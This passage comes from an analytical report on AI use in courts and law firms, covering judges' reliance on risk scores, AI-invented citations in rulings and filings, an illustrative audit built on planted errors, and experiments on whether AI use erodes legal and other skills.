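The trial included only one judge, and these were interim data. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the trial's design may have weakened the effect. A judge who gets a score in only half her cases might largely ignore it to treat everyone alike, whereas she might build her routine around the score if she had one in every case. They also suggest that a judge may respond less to a tool that she has seen make mistakes, or one that labels too many people high-risk. A court should therefore be cautious about using the 5.6 points to predict the effect of giving every judge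 a score in every case.

A court could still easily copy the comparison with hidden advice. In a randomly chosen tenth of cases, it could withhold its tool's recommendation until the judge has decided, then compare how often her decisions match the recommendation in those cases and in the rest. If they match 80% of the time when she hasn't seen the recommendation and 97% of the time when she has, the tool is changing many of her decisions. The court would still have to find out whether the changes are improvements.

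### Why judges depart from scores

Virginia introduced risk scores into felony sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants who scored just below the cutoff for a recommendation against prison or jail with those who scored just above it. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a jump in sentences at the cutoff shows the recommendation's influence. Defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

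Yet fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. A tool can influence judges even when they override it most of the time. Overall incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because shorter sentences for some people balanced longer ones for others, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time, the opposite of what one would expect if they were becoming over-reliant.

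Many of the overrides probably had little to do with mistakes about risk. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for young defendants would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but it rose by only four. A judge may spare a 19-year-old because she considers him less to blame, even if she accepts that he is likely to reoffend. An audit that counted her decision as a wrong override would be measuring a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing.

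In the courts where the tool had most influence, judges also used their discretion to be lenient more often towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

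Judges also differ in how well they override algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a US city and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they departed from it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events.

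According to the review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which doesn't predict misconduct very well. The study covered only 62 judges, so the better group was very small. Still, the finding is an argument against both a general ban on overrides and a general assumption that they are valuable. A court would do better to show each judge how her own overrides turned out.

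### How far the evidence on scores reassures

After reviewing this research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that it does not suggest over-reliance and that risk scores have had at most modest effects. Laboratory studies also give little sign of over-reliance. In one, participants who received algorithmic advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. In another, advice made people more accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm, so they would have done better by relying on it more.

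The conclusion fairly describes the average effect, but a high override rate cannot establish it, because a judge may override a tool often and still follow it when it is wrong. Recommendations can also have a large effect on close decisions. The economist Alex Albright studied a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

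Albright's explanation is that judges face less blame for a mistake if they followed a recommendation. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, she can point out that the tool advised it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar explanation for Virginia, where sentences for sex offenders unexpectedly fell overall after the state introduced a score that authorised only longer ones. A low score may have protected judges from political criticism for leniency. Judges can rely on a tool in this way without believing it, so teaching them about automation bias, as the EU's rules encourage, would probably do little to reduce this reliance.

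Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also left out research on tools that write legal documents, so their review doesn't cover how lawyers respond to a page of persuasive prose. Most of the scores they reviewed come from fairly simple statistical formulas, and nearly all the studies are American.

### Invented cases in judgments and filings

In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions containing invented material. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* (2025) reports that a law school intern in Neals' chambers had used ChatGPT for research, and that Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity to help with drafting. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* reports that, between them, the orders misquoted state law, attributed fake quotations to defendants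 and referred to people unconnected to the case.

The failure in these cases was procedural, although they look like textbook examples of over-reliance. FedScoop reports that, by the judges' own account, nobody had reviewed the drafts before they entered the court record, and a judge who never reads a draft cannot be misled by how convincing it is. A rule that no order leaves chambers without the judge's approval would address this failure directly. The adversarial system was the safeguard that worked. Litigants pointed out the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, and the judges then withdrew the decisions.

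*What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Quebec judge mentioned earlier, whose decision cited non-existent cases, had used AI to write it. *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux, 2026) reports that the province's Superior Court annulled the arbitrator's AI-assisted award, holding that he had "delegated part of his decision-making power" by relying on invented sources. On this reasoning, an invented source is both a mistake about the law and evidence about who did the thinking. The inference is reasonable when the argument depends on the invented sources, but weaker if someone reached and explained a decision and then let a tool add a footnote.

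In England, the High Court's *Ayinde* ruling of June 2025 dealt with two cases in which lawyers had cited non-existent authorities. In one of them, a solicitor had relied on research by his own client. The court warned that lawyers who cite such authorities could face referral to their regulator or proceedings for contempt. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026). Even if a firm controls which AI tools its lawyers use, they may therefore still receive AI output through an ordinary search engine.

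### A count without a denominator

The most widely used count of such incidents is a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris. It contained 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly figure fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and the fourth stood at 117 at that point. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

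A law firm cannot use the count to estimate how likely its lawyers are to miss a fabricated citation. It would need to know how many fabricated citations reached its lawyers and how many they removed. If lawyers caught 99 out of every 100, the database would record only some of the rest, and it would miss any that the opponent and the judge both overlooked. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers decisions in which a court addressed the matter more than in passing, not all fake citations or all AI use in filings.

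Even the rate per filing is unknown. The 376 cases would amount to about one in 270 if people filed 100,000 AI-assisted documents in the third quarter, and about one in 27,000 if they filed ten million. The total also depends on how hard people look for cases and how accessible court records are, which is why Charlotin's coverage of the United States is particularly strong.

The decline in the number of known fabrications is more informative than the number itself, because AI use has almost certainly grown. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. More use and fewer known fabrications suggest that the rate of fabrication is falling. But Vernier (2026), in *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA*, counts 284 Canadian judgments that noted faulty uses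 of AI and sees no decline in Canada. Canadian courts may have become better at noticing faulty uses.

These databases also do not show that lawyers are more careful than other people. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that the figures do not establish comparative error rates and that some entries are only suspected uses of AI. For example, if people representing themselves had filed 90% of the AI-assisted documents in the courts he covers, lawyers would have the higher error rate.

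More importantly, these databases mostly record the errors that are easiest to prove, citations to cases that do not exist. Hicks describes a range of mistakes that ends with arguments that subtly hurt the client. A brief may cite only real cases but concede a point it should have contested, and the client may never learn why she lost. Fabricated citations could fall to zero while such mistakes became more common.

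### Why a draft may affect people differently from a score

A judge can disagree with a risk score with very little effort, because she can set bail as she would have done anyway and the form takes no longer to fill in. If she disagrees with a finished draft, she may have to spend an hour writing her own reasons. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a recommendation as both a source of information and a default action that is difficult or risky to depart from. In their model, a judge may follow a tool that she thinks is probably wrong because following it is easier or safer. With a draft, she faces the work of rewriting as well as any fear of blame she would have had in departing from a score.

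A judge can also compare a score with her own impression of the defendant. In Wisconsin, the judge had information about each case besides the PSA. But a draft, like the summaries in the eviction case, can shape a judge's impression by leaving out a fact.

Polished prose can also give a false impression of care. When people wrote all the drafts, a well-organised memo with exact citations was some evidence that its author had worked hard on it, and a muddled one was a reason to check it. An LLM writes equally polished paragraphs about real and non-existent cases, so a partner who has learned to judge juniors by their prose has to stop doing so.

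In other respects, a draft is easier to resist than a bare score, because it gives reasons that a reviewer can check. Lawyers who know that LLMs invent cases may also be more suspicious of a draft than judges are of an official score. Reviewers may therefore catch more of the checkable errors in drafts and fewer of the omissions. A court can test this prediction on its own staff.

### An audit with planted errors

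A court can measure over-reliance by giving reviewers drafts whose errors it already knows. Suppose that ten reviewers at a housing tribunal check 360 AI drafts from closed cases, 36 each. Every draft answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the landlord had notice of a defect. Two experienced judges have confirmed that 300 of the drafts are right. The other 60 each contain a planted error that makes the answer wrong. The results, which are invented for illustration, might look like this:

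| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A case that does not exist | 10 of 10 |
| A wrong date or sum | 9 of 10 |
| A quotation that is not in the source | 8 of 10 |
| A real case that decided something else | 6 of 10 |
| A recent decision left out | 5 of 10 |
| A decisive fact left out | 4 of 10 |
| **Total** | **42 of 60** |

The reviewers caught 70% of the 60 planted errors. With so few errors, chance could have moved that figure quite a lot. The standard error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 60, or about 0.059, and 1.96 times that is about 0.12, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 58% to 82%. To narrow it to five points either side, the tribunal would need about 320 planted errors. The results for each type of error are much less certain. For example, the reviewers caught four of the ten omitted facts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%.

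The 300 correct drafts are just as important. Suppose the reviewers wrongly overrode nine of them, or 3%, and the tool is normally right 95% of the time. Joint accuracy would be 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 95.7%, slightly better than the tool alone. But the 95% interval for wrong overrides runs from about 1% to 5%. At 5%, joint accuracy would fall to about 93.8%, and review would make the tribunal less accurate. The tribunal would have good evidence that its reviewers catch most errors, but would not know whether they improve its decisions overall. To find out, it should add more correct drafts as well as more errors.

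The audit does not yet show whether the reviewers missed 18 errors because they trusted the drafts too much or because the questions were too hard for them in the time available. The tribunal can find out by giving the same 60 files, without drafts, to a similar group of reviewers chosen at random. If that group answers 54 correctly, the faulty drafts apparently caused the first group to get 12 more answers wrong, a difference of 20 percentage points (95% interval roughly 6 to 34), which would be over-reliance. If the group without drafts also gets only 42 right, the drafts probably did little harm, and the reviewers need more time or better knowledge of housing law. Changing the screen to delay or reshape the tool's advice would reduce over-reliance but would not help reviewers who lack time or knowledge.

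The audit could overstate how well reviewers perform in everyday work. One draft in six contains an error, compared with one in 20 in normal work, so reviewers may soon become unusually alert. People also tend to plant errors that they would easily recognise. The tribunal can reduce this problem by running the tool on old cases and reusing the mistakes it makes. Ideally, it would mix the test drafts into ordinary work at a realistic rate, after telling reviewers that this will happen but not when. It should use only closed cases, so that a missed error cannot cause a real tenant to lose her home.

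Managers should not use the results to rank reviewers, because six errors each are too few. If all ten reviewers truly catch 70% of errors, each has about a 7% chance of catching two or fewer out of six, and there is about a 52% chance that at least one of them will. If the tribunal reprimanded anyone who scored that low, it would have roughly even odds of reprimanding someone who is as good as everyone else. It could instead give each reviewer her own results privately, publish the combined figures, and repeat the audit after six months with new errors to see whether the reviewers have begun to check less carefully.

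## Testing whether AI use weakens legal skill

If the housing tribunal's reviewers catch fewer planted errors after six months, they may have come to trust the tool more, or they may know less housing law than they did. An audit in which every reviewer has an AI draft cannot separate these explanations, so testing whether AI use weakens skill requires reviewers to work without the tool.

### What a removal test has to compare

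In a removal test, people who have been using a tool do a task without it, and researchers compare them with similar people who never had it. The comparison is needed because almost everyone does worse without a useful tool they are used to. The junior lawyer described earlier wrote memos that deserved an 8 with an assistant and a 5 without it. That three-mark drop shows only that the assistant is useful. To find out whether using it has weakened her skill, researchers need the scores of similar juniors who spent the year without it. If they score 7, her unaided work is two marks worse than it would have been.

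Those two marks could reflect deskilling, failure to acquire skill, or both. Or she may have the skill but make less effort because an hour of instant answers has made ordinary work feel slow.

Timing helps to distinguish a drop in effort from a lack of skill. A drop in effort should fade within days, or sooner if something important depends on the result, while a lack of skill will last until the person practises or is taught. A firm that mistook a drop in effort for deskilling would train people in things they already know. A single test ten minutes after the tool is removed cannot separate the two causes, so a good study includes a later test.

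### The Minnesota trial

Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors at the University of Minnesota, published a removal test of legal reasoning in April 2026. The abstract of their paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, which appears in Centennial Man's *To AI or not to AI…* (2026), describes the study as the first empirical evidence on whether AI undermines the reasoning that lawyers depend on. About 100 second- and third-year law students did four tasks in one session of about three hours. The researchers randomly chose which students could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first task.

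| Task | Time limit | Early-AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a memo setting out the law in five sources | 75 minutes | Gemini | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Write a second memo applying the law to a client's problem | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini | Gemini |

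Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* quotes the instructions, in which each student was an associate answering a partner's email. The task involved an obscure area of law, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that can bind later owners of an object. The partner wanted the sources combined into one rule with its elements and exceptions, not summarised one after another.

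In the American Arbitration Association interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said the professors also told the early-AI group how to use Gemini. The students had to upload the sources, ask for the rule, read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions. The professors still expected these students to make little effort, and preregistered a prediction that the early-AI group would do worse once they could no longer use Gemini.

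The students wrote much better first memos with Gemini. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* puts the improvement at 50% to 70%. GIPA's *The research synthesis* (2026), a digest of research on AI and education, gives 60%, or 1.2 standard deviations, equivalent to moving from the 25th percentile to the 71st. The two groups did almost equally well on the closed-book questions, averaging 3.86 and 3.88 correct answers out of six. On the client memo, which nobody could use AI to write, the early-AI group scored 24% higher than the comparison group, although the professors had predicted it would score lower.

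### Better understanding or better notes

The trial is good evidence that an hour with AI need not leave a lawyer unable to think about the material alone. It is weaker evidence that AI improved the students' own reasoning, because Gemini's work had not entirely gone. According to Midwest Frontier AI, the students could consult their first memo while they wrote the second. Those who had used Gemini therefore had better notes in front of them, and Gemini had helped to write those notes. The multiple-choice test was the only task that the students did with neither AI nor notes, and on that test the early-AI group had no advantage. (With six questions and about 50 students in each group, the test could have missed a difference of half a question in either direction.)

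When the professors controlled for the quality of the first memo, the early-AI group's later advantage disappeared. Schwarcz thinks this clearly shows that Gemini helped students understand the rules and that this understanding carried over, but better notes would explain the result equally well.

The adjustment is also hard to interpret. A student who writes an excellent first memo alone is probably stronger than one who needed Gemini to write an equally good one. Matching students on the quality of their first memos therefore compares the early-AI group with stronger students, which would shrink that group's advantage whatever its cause. A future trial could separate the effect of understanding from the effect of having notes by taking the first memo away from a random half of each group.

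The distinction matters when a judge interrupts an associate at a hearing with a question that her notes do not cover, but it hardly matters for much other legal work, because she still has her notes.

In Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader raised a different objection, that 75 minutes might have been too short to absorb the sources and write a memo. If so, the comparison group would have only skimmed the sources, and the trial would have compared AI-assisted reading with rushed reading. Schwarcz replied that the sources ran to 12 pages and under 5,000 words, the memo was about 750 words, and the professors had tested the time limit beforehand. At 250 words a minute, reading the sources once takes about 20 minutes, although few people read unfamiliar law that fast.

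Schwarcz also pointed out that the comparison group took 69 of the 75 minutes on average, while the early-AI group took about 61. He reads this as a sign that the students had enough time. It could equally mean that many of them worked until the limit and would have used more time. The professors did not record how long anyone spent reading, so the objection could be right. Even if it is, lawyers often work under such limits, so the result would still apply to them.

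### Strong memos that got worse

In the last task, everyone used Gemini to improve the client memo. Students who started below the average generally improved, and those who started above it generally declined. The change ranged from a gain of 1.91 points for the lowest scorer to a loss of 8.08 for the highest, according to GIPA.

Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted small wording changes that made careful analysis less precise, though he calls this speculation. In an earlier trial of o1-preview and a legal research tool, he and his colleagues found that AI helped the strongest students too, which suggests that the problem may be hurried revision rather than AI help in general.

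Some of the pattern could also come from chance. Suppose two memos are equally good, but one gets 30 points from a generous grader and the other gets 26 from a strict one. If the students resubmit both unchanged and each gets 28, the first memo seems to have lost two points and the second to have gained two. Nobody in the trial revised without Gemini, so the data cannot show how much of the decline came from Gemini, fatigue or luck in the first grading. The trial is therefore only moderate evidence against letting AI rewrite a finished draft.

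### Three trials in which people gave up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result from three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In each experiment, some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes, the sidebar disappeared without warning, leaving three problems to solve without it. The comparison group never had AI.

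| Experiment | Solved without AI (AI earlier / never) | Skipped without AI (AI earlier / never) |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, 354 people | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions again, 667 people | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension, 201 people | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overstates the damage. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI sidebar could pass that check by copying its answers. The check removed 41 of the 163 people in the comparison group and only six of the 191 in the AI group, so the remaining comparison group was probably stronger. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced this check with a short test before anyone had AI. The gap in problems solved fell from 16 percentage points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

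These results do not show deskilling, because people do not forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Missed practice probably explains part of the gap, because the comparison group in the second experiment had just worked through 11 problems by hand. Reduced effort may explain another part. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people think a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder.

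The participants also had little reason to persist, because their pay did not depend on correct answers and the researchers told them there was no penalty for wrong ones. A lawyer whose client may lose her home has much more reason to keep going. A bored reviewer with 40 drafts may be more like the participants, although even she would be accountable for her mistakes.

None of the three experiments included a later test, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted until the next morning.

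### Programmers learning something new

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes an experiment closer to a trainee's situation. They asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) with or without an AI assistant. Those who had used the assistant scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz taken without AI. Contractor and Reyes cite this in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) as one of the few studies of learning in a work setting.

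The participants could already program but did not know the library, so the result is evidence of failure to acquire a skill rather than loss of one. A trainee lawyer who asks an AI assistant to draft her first lease is in much the same situation, since she can read a contract but does not yet know how a lease works. However, the study was small and measured what people had learned shortly after one session. It does not show whether the programmers who used AI would have caught up after a month of working with the library.

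### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best evidence of loss in experts comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool to help detect adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies performed without the tool, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

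| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by six percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later 648 patients, 39 more than they did. Every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, the researchers told GI & Hepatology News, and the size of the drop surprised the team.

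This is the only one of these studies in which experienced professionals used AI in real work for months. But it did not randomly assign doctors to use the tool, and it had no control group working without it over the same period. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including changes in the patients, the season and longer-term trends. If patients in the later months had fewer adenomas, the rate would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

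Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. A doctor who is used to the tool pointing out suspicious tissue may search less actively when it is off. The researchers described "a genuine change in behavior". Habit would be the likely explanation if the rate recovered within a week of switching the tool off for good, while deskilling would be more likely if recovery took months of practice. Patients would be equally badly off in the meantime, but the hospital would know whether its doctors needed retraining or only a reminder to search actively.

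The analogy with law is strongest for searching. A judge who relies on highlighting may look less carefully at an unmarked page, much as the doctor may look less carefully at an unmarked image. The analogy is weaker for working out what a precedent means, which takes longer and leaves written reasons that someone else can criticise.

### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes ran a trial with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly assigned which students could use generative AI. About a week later, all the students took another test and wrote another essay on the same topic without any help. They did not know this second assessment was coming, and very few had studied in between.

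Students who had been allowed AI got about 63% of the questions right in the first session, compared with 56% for the others. They were also more likely to break the rules during the test, which the researchers estimate could explain up to a third of the gap. A week later they still led by about 55% to 50%. Their unaided essays were clearer and more relevant to the question, but the small improvement in overall quality could be due to chance.

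The researchers also used an LLM to sort the students' ChatGPT conversations. About half of those who used AI had worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and about a third had it do the work for them. While they had AI, the second group wrote much better essays, by 0.54 standard deviations, but this advantage was gone a week later, when they worked without it. Those who had asked for explanations wrote somewhat better essays than the comparison group a week later, by 0.22 standard deviations, but a difference that size could easily arise by chance in a group this small (p = 0.216).

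The evidence does not establish that asking for explanations made students better writers, partly because students chose how to use AI. Those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic and might have learned more under any rules. The firmer finding is that a good essay written with AI did not indicate that its author could write one alone.

When researchers measure work done with AI, weaker performers often gain most. But in this study's test straight after learning, students in the lowest quarter by admissions test score gained almost nothing from access to AI (0.06 standard deviations), while those in the second-highest quarter gained 0.40. The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result should worry law firms that hope AI will help their weakest juniors most. A tool could bring juniors' finished memos closer in quality while the differences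 in what they know grow.

Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for testing them. Students who were not allowed to use AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, about five times the actual effect. Those who had used it guessed 3.8 points, which was much closer.

### What could reconcile the results

Julian Nyarko, who co-chairs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, calls the evidence on deskilling "complicated" in Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). The studies differ in so many ways that no one can confidently attribute their results to any single difference.

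| Study | Time with AI | Later task without AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota trial | About an hour | Closed-book questions, then a memo with notes | No difference on the questions, 24% better on the memo |
| Liu and colleagues | About 10 minutes | Fractions or reading | 6 to 16 points worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | One session | Quiz on a programming library | 17 points worse |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | Test and essay a week later | 5 points better on the test |
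| Budzyń and colleagues | Three months | Colonoscopy | 6 points worse than before AI |

The length of use cannot explain why the randomised trials disagree. All four teams gave people AI for a single session, and the shortest sessions produced some of the largest losses. No team varied the length of use within its own trial, so the trials cannot show what a year of use would do. Longer use might deepen the losses, or people might learn to use AI without these losses.

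A more promising explanation is that people learn more when AI explains things than when it answers for them. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. Of the people who had AI, 61% said they mainly used it to get answers, and those participants later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%.

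But people who had the sidebar and reported never using it solved 89%. They had worked under nearly the same conditions as the comparison group, so the sidebar can hardly have made them better. With only 37 people in this group, some of the difference may be luck, but they were probably also more able or more determined in ways that the short test at the start had missed. Those who asked for hints could also have been more able or determined. The data therefore show that people who asked for answers did worse later, but not that asking for answers was the cause.

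Experiments in which researchers choose the kind of AI help are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes pooled their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments on learning and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. The losses often came from settings where AI could do the practice for the learner. In one, high-school students with ordinary GPT-4 solved more practice problems but scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on a later exam without it. The gains often came from AI used as a coach, and in one experiment guided study with AI worked better than unguided access. These results make the explanation fairly convincing for students. Neither the Minnesota professors nor the Polish doctors tested it, so applying it to lawyers is an inference.

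Whether people read the sources may matter as much. The Minnesota students were told to read them and check Gemini's answer. At Middlebury, students who could use AI spent about 10% more of their time reading and searching and 12% less writing. Participants in the fractions experiments had nothing comparable to read. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. To do so, the Minnesota professors would have needed a group that received Gemini's summary without the sources.

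The tasks also differed in whether people could reuse their earlier work. The answer to one fraction problem does not help with the next, but a good statement of the law helps with every question about it. The Minnesota results give this some support, since the early-AI group did better only when the students had their notes. Another reader at Leiter Reports suggested that AI may help most when the lawyer has to apply an existing legal framework. It might help less, or do harm, when she has to build a framework herself, for example to advise a family that disagrees about what it wants. None of these studies included such a task.

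Students in the Minnesota and Middlebury trials could earn more by doing well, but participants in the three online experiments could not. The students may therefore have paid closer attention to the AI's output and tried harder after losing access to it. A researcher could test this cheaply by repeating the fractions experiment and paying half of the participants for each correct answer. If the gap disappeared among the paid participants, reduced effort would be the main cause.

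Using AI could increase what a trainee learns per hour of research but reduce what she learns from research overall. The Middlebury students spent about 33 minutes on the task with or without AI, because the laboratory gave them little else to do. Lawyers, however, use AI partly to finish sooner. If a trainee learns 10% more in each hour of research with AI but spends half as many hours on it, she learns 45% less from research (1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55). Whether she is better off depends on how she uses the hours she saves, which a single-session experiment cannot measure.

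### The missing study of lawyers over years

None of these studies followed judges or practising lawyers for years. Schwarcz considers the long-term effects of AI on legal skill the biggest risk, but said in May 2026 that he did not think there were any data on them. He had not been able to run a trial with experienced lawyers because he would need about 100 of them for three hours each. At $300 an hour, that would cost $90,000, which he could not afford.

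He predicts that senior lawyers will lose less than juniors because their skills are already "baked in". That is reasonable, since a lawyer who has argued 200 motions has more experience to draw on. The Polish results are a reason for caution, because the detection rate fell even among very experienced doctors. An experienced lawyer might keep the ability to draft but lose some of the alertness that makes her look for a missing case.

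Slow losses would also be hard to detect. With 50 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations. If lawyers lost a tenth of a standard deviation each year, it would take nearly six years for them to fall that far behind. To detect the loss of 0.2 standard deviations after two years, researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or fewer if they tested the same people before and after.

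It is also hard to find lawyers or judges who do not use AI. Even in the JudgeGPT trial, many judges in the control group were using other AI tools. A firm could avoid this problem by randomly assigning half of its new associates to use AI only for research and the other half to use it only for drafting. After a year, everyone would do both tasks without AI. If each group were worse than the other at the task it had used AI for, the firm would have good evidence that using AI had weakened that skill or kept people from building it. A second test after a month of unaided practice would show how quickly they could recover or catch up.

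## Training and keeping the skills that review depends on

A firm that began such a trial today would wait a year for its first results, but its new associates need training now. It has to choose what work to give them without knowing which parts of the old training made good lawyers.

### How lawyers have learned judgement

Law schools teach doctrine and legal reasoning, but lawyers have mostly learned judgement at work. Juniors read hundreds of documents to find the few that mattered, wrote research memos, and drafted contracts and pleadings for a senior lawyer to correct. Some US graduates also clerked for a judge and saw how the judge got from a file to a decision. In Bar and Bench's *What AI is taking from junior lawyers*, the disputes lawyer Yajur Mittal describes a junior who spends three days reducing 400 pages to a one-page summary that his senior barely glances at. Mittal writes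 that around the end of the second year, such a junior starts to sense when something is missing from a file and where to look for it. A judge needs the same sense to know to look for the tenant's message on page 87.

AI now does some version of all these tasks. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) surveyed 506 attorneys and found that 70% of those at law firms used AI at least weekly, mostly for research, correspondence, and creating and summarising documents. Among clerks and other staff in the federal judges' chambers that Jaitley and colleagues surveyed, legal research was the most common use of AI, at 39.8%.

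### Why reviewing may not replace drafting

Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, argues that this change removes the training that reviewers of AI output need. Cline, an AI governance lawyer, calls the difficulty a "bootstrapping problem". It goes roughly like this:

1. Junior lawyers learn to judge legal work by producing it, making mistakes and having someone correct them.
2. When AI writes the first draft, the junior reviews it instead.
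3. To review it well, she must notice a missing authority or a subtly misdescribed holding.
4. Lawyers learn to notice these things by drafting.
5. So she begins her career with a task that requires the expertise she would have gained from the task it replaced.

Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who had never run a plant by hand.

Cline makes a similar argument about research. Lawyers learn how cases relate by following citations from one to another, and a lawyer who is given the three most relevant cases and a summary gets the answer without learning this. Cline also fears that juniors will become worse at judging how strong a case is, because AI presents uncertain conclusions in confident prose. This second problem seems easier to address, because associates still find out whether a motion succeeded. They can keep learning from their predictions if they write them down before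 reading the AI's.

The argument depends most on the fourth step, which Cline supports with general research on expertise, not with any experiment on junior lawyers. Cline cites Kirschner, Sweller and Clark for the value of unguided exploration, but their paper, "Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work", argues that beginners learn better with strong guidance. The Minnesota trial also gives reason to doubt Cline's boldest claim, that a competent AI draft is worse for learning than no draft at all, because students who had used AI on a first memo did better on the next.

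Junior lawyers may also be able to learn what a bad draft looks like by reviewing, say, 40 drafts with planted errors and finding out after each one what they missed. Cline is probably right that reading 40 good motions teaches less than writing them, but this exercise differs from reading good motions because juniors look for mistakes and get feedback. Nobody has tested whether it teaches them as much as drafting does.

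Even so, the risk is real for an associate who gets a polished draft, an hour to check it and no feedback on what she missed, because she practises approving drafts rather than finding their errors.

### What lawyers and students believe

Many lawyers share Cline's worry. LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap* reports a survey of 873 legal professionals in the UK and Ireland from December 2025 and January 2026. The skills gap they most often saw among junior lawyers was in deep legal reasoning and argumentation (72%), followed by verifying and checking sources (69%). Only 2% said that AI "mainly strengthens learning".

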